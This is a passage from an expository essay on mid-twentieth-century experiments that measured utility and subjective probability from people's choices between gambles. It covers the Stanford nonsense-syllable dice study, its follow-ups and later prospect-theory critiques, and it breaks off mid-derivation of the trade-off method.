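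When a syllable came up three times in a row, most students temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. The team therefore changed the die after every throw, so that no syllable could come up twice in a row. Students soon stopped paying attention to the syllables and looked only at the money. From then on, the experimenter waited until just before the roll to announce which syllable went with which outcome. This must have helped to keep the chances even, since a student who did not know which outcome ZOJ would go with had no reason to favour either side.

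### A theory with finitely many outcomes

A complete test of Ramsey's axioms would take infinitely many choices, so the experimenters needed a theory they could test with a limited number. Davidson and Suppes (1956) give one in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*. Their theory keeps Ramsey's order, measuring utility before subjective probability, but differs from his in three ways: the number of outcomes is finite, the outcomes are equally spaced in utility, and nobody has to choose between a gamble and a sure thing.

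The most important axiom concerns equal spacing. If *x* is the next outcome above *y*, and *u* is the next above *v*, then the person is indifferent between "*x* if ZOJ, *v* if ZEJ" and "*u* if ZOJ, *y* if ZEJ". To satisfy this axiom, the experimenter must find prizes that are evenly spaced for this person. It is not a rule of rationality, because a sensible person can have prizes that are unevenly spaced. The other axioms are more familiar. For example, preferences must put the outcomes in order, the swap test must succeed with every pair of different outcomes, and if two gambles are equally good and one gives the better outcome on ZOJ, the other must give the better outcome on ZEJ.

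The theory needs at least five outcomes. With four, the only useful comparison that avoids sure things is between an even chance of the best and worst and an even chance of the middle two. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and utilities of 7, 6, 1 and 0 both predict indifference, because the comparison doesn't determine the size of the middle step. A fifth outcome adds two comparisons that make all four steps equal. The utilities are then unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

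Davidson and colleagues treated each student as a separate experiment and made no claim about people in general. They had five hypotheses about him:

1. He prefers more money to less. They took this for granted.
2. The die passes the swap test, whatever the sums of money.
3. There are six sums of money that he finds equally spaced in utility.
4. When he bets on some other event, and three of the four sums in the two gambles are fixed, no more than one value of the fourth makes the gambles equally good.
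5. His measured degree of belief in that event does not depend on which sums the gambles contain.

### Six sums of money

The experimenter assigned a utility of −1 to a loss of 4¢ and +1 to a gain of 6¢. With these sums, the average value of the offers was slightly above zero, so the student would expect roughly to break even. The sums also had no obvious symmetry to influence him. The experimenter then looked for four more sums, called *c*, *d*, *f* and *g*. In the table, "6¢ or *c*" means 6¢ on one syllable and *c* on the other.

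| Sum | Utility | Found by making these equally good | In utilities | If utility is proportional to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | −3 | "6¢ or *c*" and a certain loss of 4¢ | 1 − 3 = −1 − 1 | −14¢ |
| *d* | 3 | "*d* or *c*" and "6¢ or −4¢" | 3 − 3 = 1 − 1 | 16¢ |
| *f* | −5 | "*d* or *f*" and "6¢ or *c*" | 3 − 5 = 1 − 3 | −24¢ |
| *g* | 5 | "*g* or *f*" and "6¢ or −4¢" | 5 − 5 = 1 − 1 | 26¢ |

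As in Ramsey's comparisons, the equal beliefs cancel in the equations. Each step depends on the ones before it, so an error in *c* affects everything that follows.

The experimenters could not observe indifference directly. Mosteller and Nogee's players had wavered between accepting and refusing the same bet, but the Stanford students almost always repeated their earlier choices, perhaps because their gambles were much simpler. The team therefore looked for where a student switched from one gamble to the other, and recorded a range for each sum instead of an exact value.

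In the report's example, the experimenter already knows that *c* is between −11¢ and −10¢ and that *d* is between 11¢ and 12¢. To find the lower limit of *f*, he offers "12¢ or *x*" against "6¢ or −11¢" and varies *x*:

| *x* | The student chooses |
|---|---|
| −16¢ | "12¢ or *x*" |
| −20¢ | "6¢ or −11¢" |
| −18¢ | "6¢ or −11¢" |
| −17¢ | "12¢ or *x*" |

The student switches between −18¢ and −17¢, and the lower limit is −18¢. By choosing "6¢ or −11¢" over "12¢ or −18¢", he shows that the utilities of 12¢ and −18¢ add up to no more than those of 6¢ and −11¢. The utility of 6¢ is 1 and that of −11¢ is at most −3, so their total is at most −2. Since 12¢ has a utility of at least 3, −18¢ has a utility of at most −5. The amount with a utility of exactly −5 therefore can't be a bigger loss than 18¢.

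To find the upper limit, the experimenter uses the opposite ends of the ranges and offers "11¢ or *x*" against "6¢ or −10¢". If the student takes the first gamble when *x* is −15¢ but not when it is −16¢, *f* is between −18¢ and −15¢. Uncertainty accumulates as the scale grows, so the range for *f* is three cents wide, while the ranges for *c* and *d* were each only one cent wide.

The procedure took a little under an hour on average, but the experimenter had to do calculations during the session and choose each offer based on earlier answers. A student could notice that the offers were closing in on his switching point. To prevent this, the experimenter mixed the series for the two limits and sometimes added dummy offers, but the best protection was to guess the switching point well enough to need few offers. The design also requires many closely graded prizes, such as amounts of money.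 For this reason, Davidson and Suppes abandoned equal spacing in a follow-up study with phonograph records, *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956). They called the earlier step from indifference to ranges "elaborate and somewhat inelegant".

### Checks and corrections

The evidence that a student has a utility function comes from further comparisons, because almost any student would produce four ranges. If the six sums are equally spaced in utility, "6¢ or *f*" must be as good as "−4¢ or *c*", since 1 − 5 equals −1 − 3. The experimenter used this comparison to measure *c* again. Because *f* is known less precisely than *c* was, the new range should be at least as wide as the old one and contain it. If *c* was first between −11¢ and −10¢, a new range of −12¢ to −9¢ passes, but one of −14¢ to −12¢ fails.

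After finding *g*, the experimenter made three more checks of this kind. One measured *c* a third time, and the others worked back from the rest of the scale to the original −4¢ and 6¢. These checks answer the criticism of Mosteller and Nogee, because a student's choices could fail them. They are easier to pass when the ranges are wide, however, because a wide new range is more likely to contain the old one. The hypothesis of equal spacing implied thirteen comparisons. The experimenters used four to build the scale and four to check it, and left out the other five, which all involved a sure thing.

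The comparison that fixed *c* still included a sure thing, the certain loss of 4¢. A student who enjoys gambling will accept a larger possible loss to avoid it, so his *c* will come out too low. Suppose that his utility is proportional to money and that gambling is worth an extra 1¢ to him. Then *c* comes out at −16¢ instead of −14¢, which makes *d* 18¢ and *f* −28¢. When the experimenter measures *c* again, using only gambles, he gets −18¢. The error has doubled from 2¢ to 4¢, and because the second value is lower than the first, the experimenter can tell that the first was too low.

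To correct for this, the experimenter raised *c* by a cent, found *d* and *f* again, and repeated the check. In this example, −15¢ leads to a second measurement of −16¢, and only −14¢ leads to a matching one. If a student disliked gambling, the experimenter lowered *c* instead. A third of the students needed a correction, and for all but one of them a single cent was enough. Davidson and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that the utility of gambling distorts small bets less than people had supposed. But a check that succeeds only after the experimenter adjusts *c* is weak evidence for the student's utility function, so most of the evidence comes from the other three checks.

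### Measuring a belief with a four-sided die

After measuring a student's utilities, the experimenter could measure a subjective probability other than one half. The team made another die with two opposite ends rounded, so that it could land on only four sides, and put a different nonsense syllable on each of the four. The student could bet on one syllable, such as ZEJ, or on "the field", meaning any of the other three. He practised a few times without money before the real offers began.

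Let *E* be the event that ZEJ comes up, and write s(*E*) for the student's degree of belief in it. One gamble gives an outcome with utility *x* if ZEJ comes up and *y* if it doesn't. The other gives *u* if it does and *v* if it doesn't. If the student is indifferent, then

s(*E*) × *x* + [1 − s(*E*)] × *y* = s(*E*) × *u* + [1 − s(*E*)] × *v*

and solving for the belief gives

s(*E*) = (*v* − *y*) / [(*x* − *u*) + (*v* − *y*)]

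The numerator is what the student gains by holding the second gamble if ZEJ does not appear. The other term in the denominator, *x* − *u*, is what he gains by holding the first gamble if ZEJ appears. The formula extends Ramsey's, which covered only the case where one option is certain and *u* equals *v*.

Suppose the student is indifferent between "*d* if ZEJ, −4¢ if not" and "*c* if ZEJ, 6¢ if not". The utilities are 3 and −1 for the first gamble and −3 and 1 for the second, so

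s(*E*) = (1 + 1) / [(3 + 3) + (1 + 1)] = 2/8 = 1/4

The experimenters kept three of the sums fixed and varied the one that started at −4¢. If a student whose utility is proportional to money became indifferent only when that sum reached 1¢, which has a utility of 0, his degree of belief in ZEJ would be 1/7. If the sum fell between two points on the scale, the experimenters estimated its utility by drawing a straight line between them. They also carried over the uncertainty about *c* and *d*, so the result was again a range.

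They measured the same belief with two other sets of sums. If the degree of belief was 1/4, "*g* if ZEJ, *c* if not" should be as good as a certain loss of 4¢, and "*f* if ZEJ, *d* if not" as good as a certain gain of 6¢. If the three ranges had no value in common, the student had no single degree of belief that the method could measure.

Both added comparisons again use sure things, which the team had tried to avoid, but a taste for gambling would push their results in opposite directions. If gambling itself adds 0.4 units of utility for a student whose true degree of belief is 0.25, the first comparison will give 0.30 and the second 0.20. Comparing the results could therefore reveal the distortion if the ranges were narrow enough.

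The formula assumes that s(*E*) and s(not *E*) add up to 1, which the experiment did not test. Without this assumption, the formula gives only the ratio of s(*E*) to s(*E*) + s(not *E*). It would also give 1/4 for a student who believed to degree 0.2 that ZEJ would come up and to degree 0.6 that it would not.

The theory requires a person to believe in an event at least as strongly as in any narrower event it includes, but it does not require full additivity, the law that degrees of belief in incompatible events add up. A student could believe in each of the four faces to degree 0.2, and in the field against each to degree 0.8, without breaking any axiom, even though the beliefs in the four faces add up to only 0.8.

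Davidson and colleagues left additivity out partly because some experiments suggested that people's beliefs often lack it. The other reason is mathematical and comes from using a finite scale. With four equally spaced outcomes, the differences in utility are one, two or three steps, so the formula can give a degree of belief of 1/4 (one step against three) or 2/5 (two against three). But as Davidson and Suppes point out, no combination of steps gives their sum, 13/20. Ramsey could derive additivity because he assumed outcomes of every value.

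## What did the Stanford experiment find, and how much does it show?

All 19 students passed the swap test with the nonsense-syllable dice, and 15 of them also passed the checks on their utilities. Davidson and colleagues concluded that these 15 chose as though they were maximising expected utility, at least for small sums during a single session.

Two of the four students who failed did not want to gamble with their pay and would have preferred the stapling. Davidson and colleagues later thought it had been a mistake to persuade these two to take part. The other two were extremely tense, asked for advice, and commented that they had no system. The checks gain some support from having caught two students who seemed to know they were choosing erratically. But a failed check shows only that a student's choices are inconsistent, not which choice was the mistake.

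### Curves that were not straight lines

The experimenters compared each student's utilities with those of someone who values every cent equally and so always chooses the gamble with the higher average payment. The table gives these linear utilities beside the ranges for three students. The experimenters had fixed the utilities of −4¢ and 6¢ for everyone.

| Utility | If every cent counts equally | Subject 1 | Subject 8 | Subject 2 |
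|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26¢ | 14¢ to 18¢ | 23¢ to 28¢ | 31¢ to 36¢ |
| 3 | 16¢ | 11¢ to 12¢ | 14¢ to 17¢ | 12¢ to 18¢ |
| 1 | 6¢ | 6¢ | 6¢ | 6¢ |
| −1 | −4¢ | −4¢ | −4¢ | −4¢ |
| −3 | −14¢ | −11¢ to −10¢ | −14¢ to −13¢ | −12¢ to −11¢ |
| −5 | −24¢ | −18¢ to −15¢ | −25¢ to −21¢ | −34¢ to −30¢ |

Subject 1's utility curve is clearly not a straight line, because the 10¢ between −4¢ and 6¢ are worth 2 units of utility to him, and so are the next 5¢ or 6¢ of winnings. The ranges for Subject 8 and two other students all include the linear values. The remaining 12 students each have at least one range that excludes the linear value.

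Of the 60 ranges for the 15 students, 19 lie wholly above the linear value, 20 include it and 21 lie wholly below it. For the two losses, 17 of the 30 ranges are above the linear value, which means that a smaller loss had the same utility as linear utility would give to a larger one. For the two gains, 19 of the 30 are below it, so a smaller gain was enough. Only four ranges are further from zero than the linear value, all for Subjects 2 and 9.

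Most students would therefore have paid a little to avoid a small loss, and a little for a chance of a small win. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had proposed this kind of curve in 1948, and Davidson and colleagues described their students' curves as miniature versions of it. They also found a "fairly striking" similarity to the Harvard results. Between a loss of 5¢ and a gain of about 4¢, all but one of Mosteller and Nogee's players preferred to avoid risk, and nine of the Stanford students clearly did in roughly the same range. For slightly larger gains, 13 of the Harvard players and 10 of the Stanford students tended to prefer the riskier option. But nobody took part in both experiments, and the Harvard curves depend on the assumption that the players believed the stated odds.

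If Subject 1 in the Stanford experiment disliked all gambles equally, that dislike alone can't explain his curve. Someone who values every cent equally and dislikes both gambles equally will choose "*x* or −4¢" over "6¢ or 11¢" only when *x* is more than 21¢, but Subject 1 had already switched to it by 18¢. His comparison of a gamble with a certain loss of 4¢, and the steps that followed, don't rule the explanation out. If he valued every cent equally but disliked gambling as much as losing 2¢, that comparison would put the utility of −3 at −10¢, and the later steps would give 12¢, −16¢ and 18¢. All four sums lie within his ranges.

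The assumption that he disliked both gambles equally may not be quite true. Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1957), in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, found that a person's liking for gambling varied with the average payment and with the gap between the two prizes. None of their 16 subjects disliked every gamble, and only two liked them all. But they measured this liking by assuming that money has linear utility, so curvature in utility may explain some of what they found. Their model also predicted students' choices less accurately than average payments did. Their results weaken the claim that a taste for gambling cancels out, but they aren't a convincing alternative explanation of the Stanford curves.

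### How easily could an inconsistent student pass?

Each of the four checks produced a new range that had to contain the old one, so its lower limit could be no higher than the old lower limit and its upper limit no lower than the old upper limit. Suppose a student's answers in the checks were unrelated to his earlier answers, and each of the eight limits independently had an even chance of satisfying its condition. He would then have a 1 in 256 chance of passing all four checks.

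But the experimenter could adjust *c* until the first check succeeded. Without that check, six limits remain, and the chance of passing rises to 1 in 64. Wide ranges raise it much further. If each limit had an 80 percent chance of satisfying its condition, an erratic student would pass about 26 percent of the time. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate these chances, which surely differed from student to student.

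Subject 8's four ranges were 1¢, 3¢, 4¢ and 5¢ wide, about what we would expect from someone who valued every cent equally and answered consistently. Subject 7's were 1¢, 7¢, 11¢ and 13¢ wide. For him, a utility of −5 could correspond to any loss from 7¢ to 18¢, so his success in the checks is much weaker evidence. Erratic answers can widen a range, and the experimenter carried the extra width into the next step, so inconsistency early in the session could make the later checks easier to pass.

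The underlying difficulty is that the theory doesn't allow for error. It assumes that someone who chooses one gamble over another will never reverse that choice in the same session, unless the two are exactly equal in value. Davidson and colleagues admitted that this was "unrealistically strong" in general, although it had held up in their controlled setting. They thought Mosteller and Nogee's statistical definition of indifference was better in this respect, but found it hard to say what would confirm an interval scale on that approach.

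Davidson soon dropped the assumption. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) start by observing that a person offered the same options repeatedly does not always make the same choice. They considered treating every reversal as indifference, but thought that people would then count as indifferent between almost everything. Without a model of error, an experimenter can't tell how often a sensible student will fail the test because of one slip, or how often an erratic one will pass.

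Still, Davidson and Suppes acknowledged that the checks gave the experiment an advantage over their next method, which produces numerical utilities whatever a person chooses. Those utilities mean little until they have been used to predict further choices correctly.

### The same students, days or weeks later

Eight of the 15 students returned for a second measurement, some after a few days and others after several weeks. Three of them reproduced all their earlier ranges to the cent, although nobody had given them any hint of their previous answers. Two students returned a third time, and both exactly repeated their results from the second session.

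Davidson and colleagues compared 48 pairs of ranges from different sessions. The ranges overlapped in 42 pairs and were identical in 23 of those. Of the six pairs that did not overlap, four came from Subject 4, a foreign student who had some difficulty with the language, and the other two missed overlapping by only 1¢.

The total of 48 counts some of the evidence twice. It includes eight comparisons between the first and third sessions of the two students who came three times, which add no new evidence because their third sessions were identical to their second. Comparing only the first and second sessions gives 32 pairs. Of these, 26 overlapped, including 14 that were identical, and six did not. The proportion that overlapped falls from 88 to 81 percent.

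Overlap is also a weak test when a range is wide. Subject 7's range for a utility of −5 was −18¢ to −7¢ in the first session and −10¢ to −7¢ in the second. This counts as agreement, but the first range was too wide to show much. Subject 4's results changed completely. In his first session, he was one of the three students whose ranges fitted linear utility, and a utility of −5 corresponded to a loss of 24¢ to 29¢. In his second, it corresponded to a loss of 8¢ to 14¢.

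According to Moscati, the 1957 book reports that ten students were remeasured and nine of them had very similar curves. The 1955 report lists eight students and ten repeat sessions, so the difference probably comes from counting sessions as students. Moscati's summary of the book otherwise matches the report on the main utility results. Both give curves for 15 of 19 students, of which ten had the common shape, two had the opposite shape and three were roughly straight.

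The three exact repetitions are perhaps the most impressive result. Each matched all eight limits, which an erratic chooser was unlikely to do by luck. But stable choices are not evidence for expected utility in particular, since a student who followed some other fixed rule would also repeat his choices.

### Beliefs about a one-in-four event

The experimenters measured how strongly seven of the 15 students believed that one face of the four-sided die would come up. The objective probability was 0.25. The table gives the range from each of the three comparisons, and the last column gives the values that all three ranges share.

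| Subject | Against a gamble | Against a certain loss | Against a certain gain | Common range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.09 to 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
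| 12 | 0.41 to 1.00 | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.35 | none |
| 14 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.22 | none |

Five students gave consistent answers, and four of these had a common range entirely below 0.25. The midpoints of the five common ranges average 0.206. Davidson and colleagues compared this with the 0.195 that the psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had obtained in 1948 for the same objective probability. In Mosteller and Nogee's results, by contrast, events with an objective probability of 0.25 seemed to have a subjective probability at least that high.

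The agreement with Preston and Baratta is weaker evidence than it seems. They used a very different method and assumed that utility is linear in money, which most of the Stanford students' curves contradict. The Stanford average is also imprecise. It could be anywhere from about 0.19, if every student's belief were at the bottom of the common range, to about 0.23, if every belief were at the top.

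Even the evidence that four students underestimated the probability is weak. For each of Subjects 5, 6 and 7, only one of the three ranges excludes 0.25. For Subject 9, two ranges exclude it, but each by only 0.01. A small error in one of these measurements could have moved a student out of the group. Davidson and colleagues said they had included the probability results mainly to illustrate the method and did not consider them very important in themselves.

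A taste for gambling might explain the two failures. It raises the result of the comparison with a certain loss and lowers that of the comparison with a certain gain, and Subject 14's ranges have this pattern. If his degree of belief was about 0.205 and gambling was worth half a unit of utility to him, the three comparisons would give about 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, all within the recorded ranges. Subject 12's ranges would also be consistent if gambling was worth one unit to him, but his degree of belief would then have to be at least 0.41.

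If both explanations were correct, the average degree of belief of all seven students would be about 0.24, close to the objective probability. The experiment can't show whether they are correct, because the team left out the utility checks that involved sure things, which might have revealed how much each student liked gambling. We therefore can't conclude from the two failures that these students had no definite degree of belief, or from the five successes that people generally underestimate a one-in-four chance.

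### "Simultaneously and independently"

In their summary, Davidson and colleagues wrote that their theory offers a practicable way of "simultaneously and independently measuring utility and subjective probability". In the experiment, they measured utility first and belief afterwards, so the measurements were not simultaneous in the ordinary sense. When they needed a second session to measure belief, they repeated many of the earlier offers and measured the student's utilities again if his answers had changed.

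The measurement of the student's belief about the four-sided die depends heavily on the utilities, which are independent of that belief.

Suppose a student has the same utilities as Subject 5, with −9.5¢ at −3 and 11¢ at 3, the midpoints of the measured ranges. He is indifferent between "11¢ if ZEJ, −1.5¢ if not" and "−9.5¢ if ZEJ, 6¢ if not". On a straight line between −4¢ and 6¢, a loss of 1.5¢ has a utility of −0.5. His degree of belief in ZEJ is therefore

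(1 + 0.5) / [(3 + 3) + (1 + 0.5)] = 0.20

If the experimenter used cents in place of utilities, the same choice would give

(6 + 1.5) / [(11 + 9.5) + (6 + 1.5)] ≈ 0.27

The student underestimates the chance of ZEJ according to one calculation and overestimates it according to the other. Measuring utility first can therefore change a conclusion about belief, which is the main reason to follow Ramsey's order. But any error in the utilities also leads to an error about belief. For example, Subject 7's imprecise utilities help explain why one of his probability ranges runs from 0 to 0.27.

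Elsewhere in the report, Davidson and colleagues use the term "separate measurement", which describes their achievement better. They obtained both utility and subjective probability from choices, without assuming that students believed the stated odds or valued every cent equally. The experiment shows that this is possible for at least some people. It gives much stronger evidence about utility than about belief, because 15 students passed several checks on their utilities, while only seven took part in the measurement of a single belief.

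### Small change in a laboratory

The students' gambles ranged from a loss of 35¢ to a gain of 50¢. The largest loss was 21 minutes' pay at a dollar an hour. Curves measured in this range don't show how the same people would value a month's wages. The common preference for avoiding small losses while taking chances on small wins might also reflect playing a game for coins more than a lasting attitude to money.

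Davidson and colleagues were more worried about how they had chosen the offers. Because these depended on earlier answers, different students faced different gambles, and the team accepted that this might explain some of the differences between the curves. The experimenter also knew, while reading out an offer, which answer would support the theory. Davidson and Suppes later mentioned that the experimenter might have given students unintentional cues. Binding choices for real money would have made students less willing to please the experimenter, but a cent or two would not have deterred them much.

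Early readers of Davidson and Suppes's 1957 book admired the work but doubted that its results would apply widely. A short notice signed A. R. A. called it an important contribution to subjects "still in their infancy". The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whom Moscati quotes, described the experiment in 1957 as "the most elegant in the area". They doubted that its measurements could be repeated or applied outside the laboratory, but thought it worth finding out whether the theory held under any conditions. The economists Daniel Ellsberg and Kenneth Arrow, writing in 1958, also thought the results would be hard to extend to other situations, such as choices involving larger sums. Ellsberg added that the book was really a long and fairly technical article about one set of experiments.

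Moscati argues, more pointedly, that the team used their knowledge of psychology mainly to remove influences that the theory leaves out, so it is not very surprising that the students behaved as the theory predicts. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a test of how people usually choose. It is a weaker objection to the experiment as a measurement, since experimenters normally try to keep other factors from interfering with what they want to measure. The design also did not guarantee success, as the four failures show.

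Suppes came to share the doubts about scope. At a 1961 conference, he said experimental studies of utility were still "entirely too fragile" to support the massive claims people sometimes made for utility theory. He wanted researchers to measure utility in decisions that mattered to the people making them.

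## What have later experiments kept and what have they replaced?

The Stanford researchers spent the next few years fixing flaws in their experiment. They kept the nonsense-syllable dice and the swap test, but changed the prizes and how they treated inconsistent choices. Later researchers questioned the more basic assumption that an event with an even chance gives each of its two outcomes a weight of one half.

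### Records instead of money

In 1956 Davidson and Suppes used long-playing records as prizes. Their design no longer required evenly spaced outcomes, offers adjusted after each answer, or perfectly consistent choices. Ten students from a Stanford music course began the experiment, and seven finished all three sessions.

In each session, a student ranked six records and then made 55 choices between gambles, in random order. Each gamble gave one record if a nonsense syllable came up and another if it did not. At the end, the student drew a number from a hat to decide which choice would count, and kept the record won on that gamble.

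If the syllable has an even chance, choosing "*x* or *y*" over "*u* or *v*" implies that U(*x*) + U(*y*) is at least U(*u*) + U(*v*). Hardly any student's choices fitted together perfectly, so Davidson and Suppes added a threshold to the chosen side:

U(*x*) + U(*y*) + threshold ≥ U(*u*) + U(*v*)

They used linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value that satisfies a set of such conditions, to find the smallest threshold that made the choices consistent. The student might choose either gamble when the two sides differ by less than the threshold.

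Utilities from the first two sessions were then used to predict choices in the third. In 197 of the 385 choices, the difference in utility was too small for a clear prediction. Of the other 188 predictions, 133 (71 percent) were correct. Predictions from the students' rankings alone were correct in 90 of 136 cases (66 percent).

This is a modest improvement, but the students' tastes also changed between sessions. One said she was reconsidering Handel because she had heard some of his sonatas the night before. Only one student ranked the records consistently throughout, and for her the utilities correctly predicted 48 of 54 choices when Davidson and Suppes ignored the threshold. They had expected serious music students to have stable preferences, and admitted they were wrong.

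### Sailors and small change

When the prizes were money, the threshold allowed a person to choose a gamble that pays less whichever way the die falls. Suppose the utilities of 50¢, 45¢, −48¢ and −50¢ are 50, 46, −58 and −60, and the threshold is 7. "45¢ or −50¢" has a total utility of −14, and "50¢ or −48¢" has a total of −8. The difference of 6 is smaller than the threshold, so the model allows the person to choose the first gamble, even though its win is smaller and its loss is larger.

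Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, solved this problem by multiplying instead of adding. Their model uses a number that measures how poorly a person discriminates. The person may choose the worse gamble only if its advantage on one side of the die, multiplied by this number, is at least as large as its disadvantage on the other. The model therefore rules out choosing a gamble that pays less on both sides, since that gamble has no advantage to multiply.

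Eight sailors from Moffett Field, an air base near Stanford, took part in a test of the model. Two sessions established each sailor's utilities for sums between −39¢ and 42¢, and two later sessions supplied 70 new choices to predict. Without the allowance for poor discrimination, the utilities gave 306 correct predictions and 222 wrong ones. Predicting that the sailors would choose the higher average payment gave 257 correct and 191 wrong, with no prediction in the remaining cases. The success rates were almost the same, at 58 and 57 percent of the predictions made.

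Suppes and Walsh's statistical test favoured predictions based on utilities over those based on average payments, but they noted that this was mainly because of one sailor. Where the two sets of predictions disagreed, his utilities did better 35 times and average payments 8 times. Another sailor had linear utility, so his two sets of predictions were the same. For the other six, average payments did better 114 times and utilities 97 times. The model also required the sailors to choose the gamble with higher utility more reliably as the difference in utility grew, but they did not.

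Royden and colleagues tested the assumption that a taste for gambling cancels out, using the same sailors and dice and adding eight students. For each of 27 gambles, they found the sure sum that a person considered as good as the gamble, and took the difference between that sum and the gamble's average payment as the utility of gambling. One sailor was indifferent between losing 2¢ for certain and an even chance of winning 4¢ or losing $5. For five of the eight sailors, adding the utility of gambling to average payments predicted choices better than average payments alone. But Suppes and Walsh's utility curves predicted the sailors' choices better still, which gives some support to the original decision to explain choices by curved utility.

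### Preference as a probability

Davidson and Marschak went further and used people's inconsistent choices to define utility. Let P(*a*, *b*) be the probability that a person chooses *a* when offered *a* and *b*. A function U is a utility function if P(*a*, *b*) is at least P(*c*, *d*) exactly when U(*a*) − U(*b*) is at least U(*c*) − U(*d*), so the more reliably someone chooses one thing over another, the larger the difference in utility. Psychologists had long measured sensations in a similar way, by treating differences that people notice equally often as equal.

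The obvious test is to repeat each offer many times, but in a pilot study students apparently remembered their answers and repeated them. Davidson and Marschak therefore gave 17 students 319 different offers each and looked for sets of three choices that formed a circle. The following offers, with an even chance of each sum, show how a circle can arise:

| Offer | Choosing the first gamble implies that |
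|---|---|
| "24¢ or −6¢" against "13¢ or 5¢" | the step from 13¢ to 24¢ is larger in utility than the step from −6¢ to 5¢ |
| "38¢ or 13¢" against "31¢ or 24¢" | the step from 31¢ to 38¢ is larger than the step from 13¢ to 24¢ |
| "31¢ or 5¢" against "38¢ or −6¢" | the step from −6¢ to 5¢ is larger than the step from 31¢ to 38¢ |

No utilities can make all three statements true. A student who chose at random would produce a circle in 25 percent of such sets. The theory allows some circles because choices are partly a matter of chance. Davidson and Marschak calculated a rate of 13.75 percent for students who satisfied its stricter consistency condition. This figure assumes that all permitted combinations of choice probabilities are equally common. The students produced circles in 272 of 2,584 sets, or 10.5 percent, and the rate fell from 13.4 percent in the first session to 7.4 percent in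 the third.

When a student's first two choices could have led to a circle, the theory predicted that the third choice would avoid it. This prediction was correct 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for predictions based on average payments. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the theory's predictions used two of the student's own choices, while those based on average payments used none. The experiment also tested only some consequences of expected utility. It shows that the students compared steps in utility fairly consistently, but not that they gave each side of the die a weight of one half.

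### When an even chance weighs less than one half

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, people weight outcomes by *decision weights*, which depend on the outcomes' probabilities but can differ from them. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated these weights for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student received a flat $25 for three sessions of choosing between gambles and sure sums on a computer. The median student valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $36.

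Diminishing marginal utility could explain that answer by itself, so Tversky and Kahneman used each student's whole set of choices to estimate utility and decision weights together. They assumed this formula for the weight of a probability *p*:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61, which gives an even chance a weight of about 0.42. All 25 students gave an even chance a weight below one half. In a gamble between two gains, the better one gets this weight and the worse one gets the remaining 0.58.

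The swap test survives, because it needs only equal weights for heads and tails when each brings the better prize. But Ramsey's comparison of differences no longer works. Suppose a person is indifferent between "α if *p*, δ if not" and "β if *p*, γ if not", where *p* has an even chance and brings the better outcome in both gambles. With Greek letters standing for utilities again,

0.42α + 0.58δ = 0.42β + 0.58γ

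and rearranging gives

0.42(α − β) = 0.58(γ − δ)

so that

(α − β) / (γ − δ) = 0.58 / 0.42 ≈ 1.38

Ramsey's method records the two differences as equal, but the first is 38 percent larger than the second.

The error spreads through the scale. If the weekend away has a utility of 1 and the evening at home 0, the outcome that the experimenter records as 0.5 actually has a utility of 0.42. The one recorded as 0.75 has a utility of 0.42 + 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.66. Now suppose the person believes to degree 0.75 that the train will be on time. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives this a weight of about 0.57, so "weekend if on time, home if not" has a utility of about 0.57. That is between the utilities of the outcomes recorded as 0.5 and 0.75, so the experimenter will report a degree of belief below 0.75. The experimenter will still report exactly one half for an event that the person considers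 as likely as heads.

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) therefore suspect that the Stanford experiment overestimated how much the students' utilities favoured caution. The distortion may have been smaller than the ratio of 1.38 suggests. Prospect theory weights gains and losses separately, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weight of an even chance at about 0.45 for losses and 0.42 for gains. After the first step, the Stanford team built their scale from gambles that each set a gain against a loss, so the ratio in those comparisons would be about 1.08. But both weights come from questions about sums of up to $400 and may not apply to a few cents.

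An experimenter also can't correct everyone's utilities with a weight of 0.42. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, a recent paper by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, combines 812 estimates from 166 papers. On average, people respond too little to differences in probability, as prospect theory holds. But the estimates vary greatly between studies and depend partly on how researchers ask the questions, and much of the variation remains unexplained. Some researchers have used events with a probability of one third instead of one half, because the average person gives these a weight of about one third, but this doesn't help with a person who differs from the average.

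### Making the weight cancel

Wakker and Deneffe's *trade-off method* works whatever weights the events have. Ramsey compared a difference in utility on heads with another on tails, so he needed heads and tails to have equal weights. The trade-off method compares two differences on the same event by matching each against the same fixed difference on the other event.

In the first experiment, participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. If they had the first disease, the common operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new one only 2. If they had the second, the common operation would give them 6 years, and participants stated how many years the new one would have to give them for the two operations to be equally good. This answer was *x*₁. In the next question, *x*₁ replaced the 6 years, and participants gave a new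 number, *x*₂.

Let *s* be the weight of the second disease and *t* the weight of the first. The two answers imply that

*s* × U(*x*₁) + *t* × U(2) = *s* × U(6) + *t* × U(5)

*s* × U(*x*₂) + *t* × U(2) = *s* × U(*x*₁) + *t* × U(5)

Rearranging both equations gives

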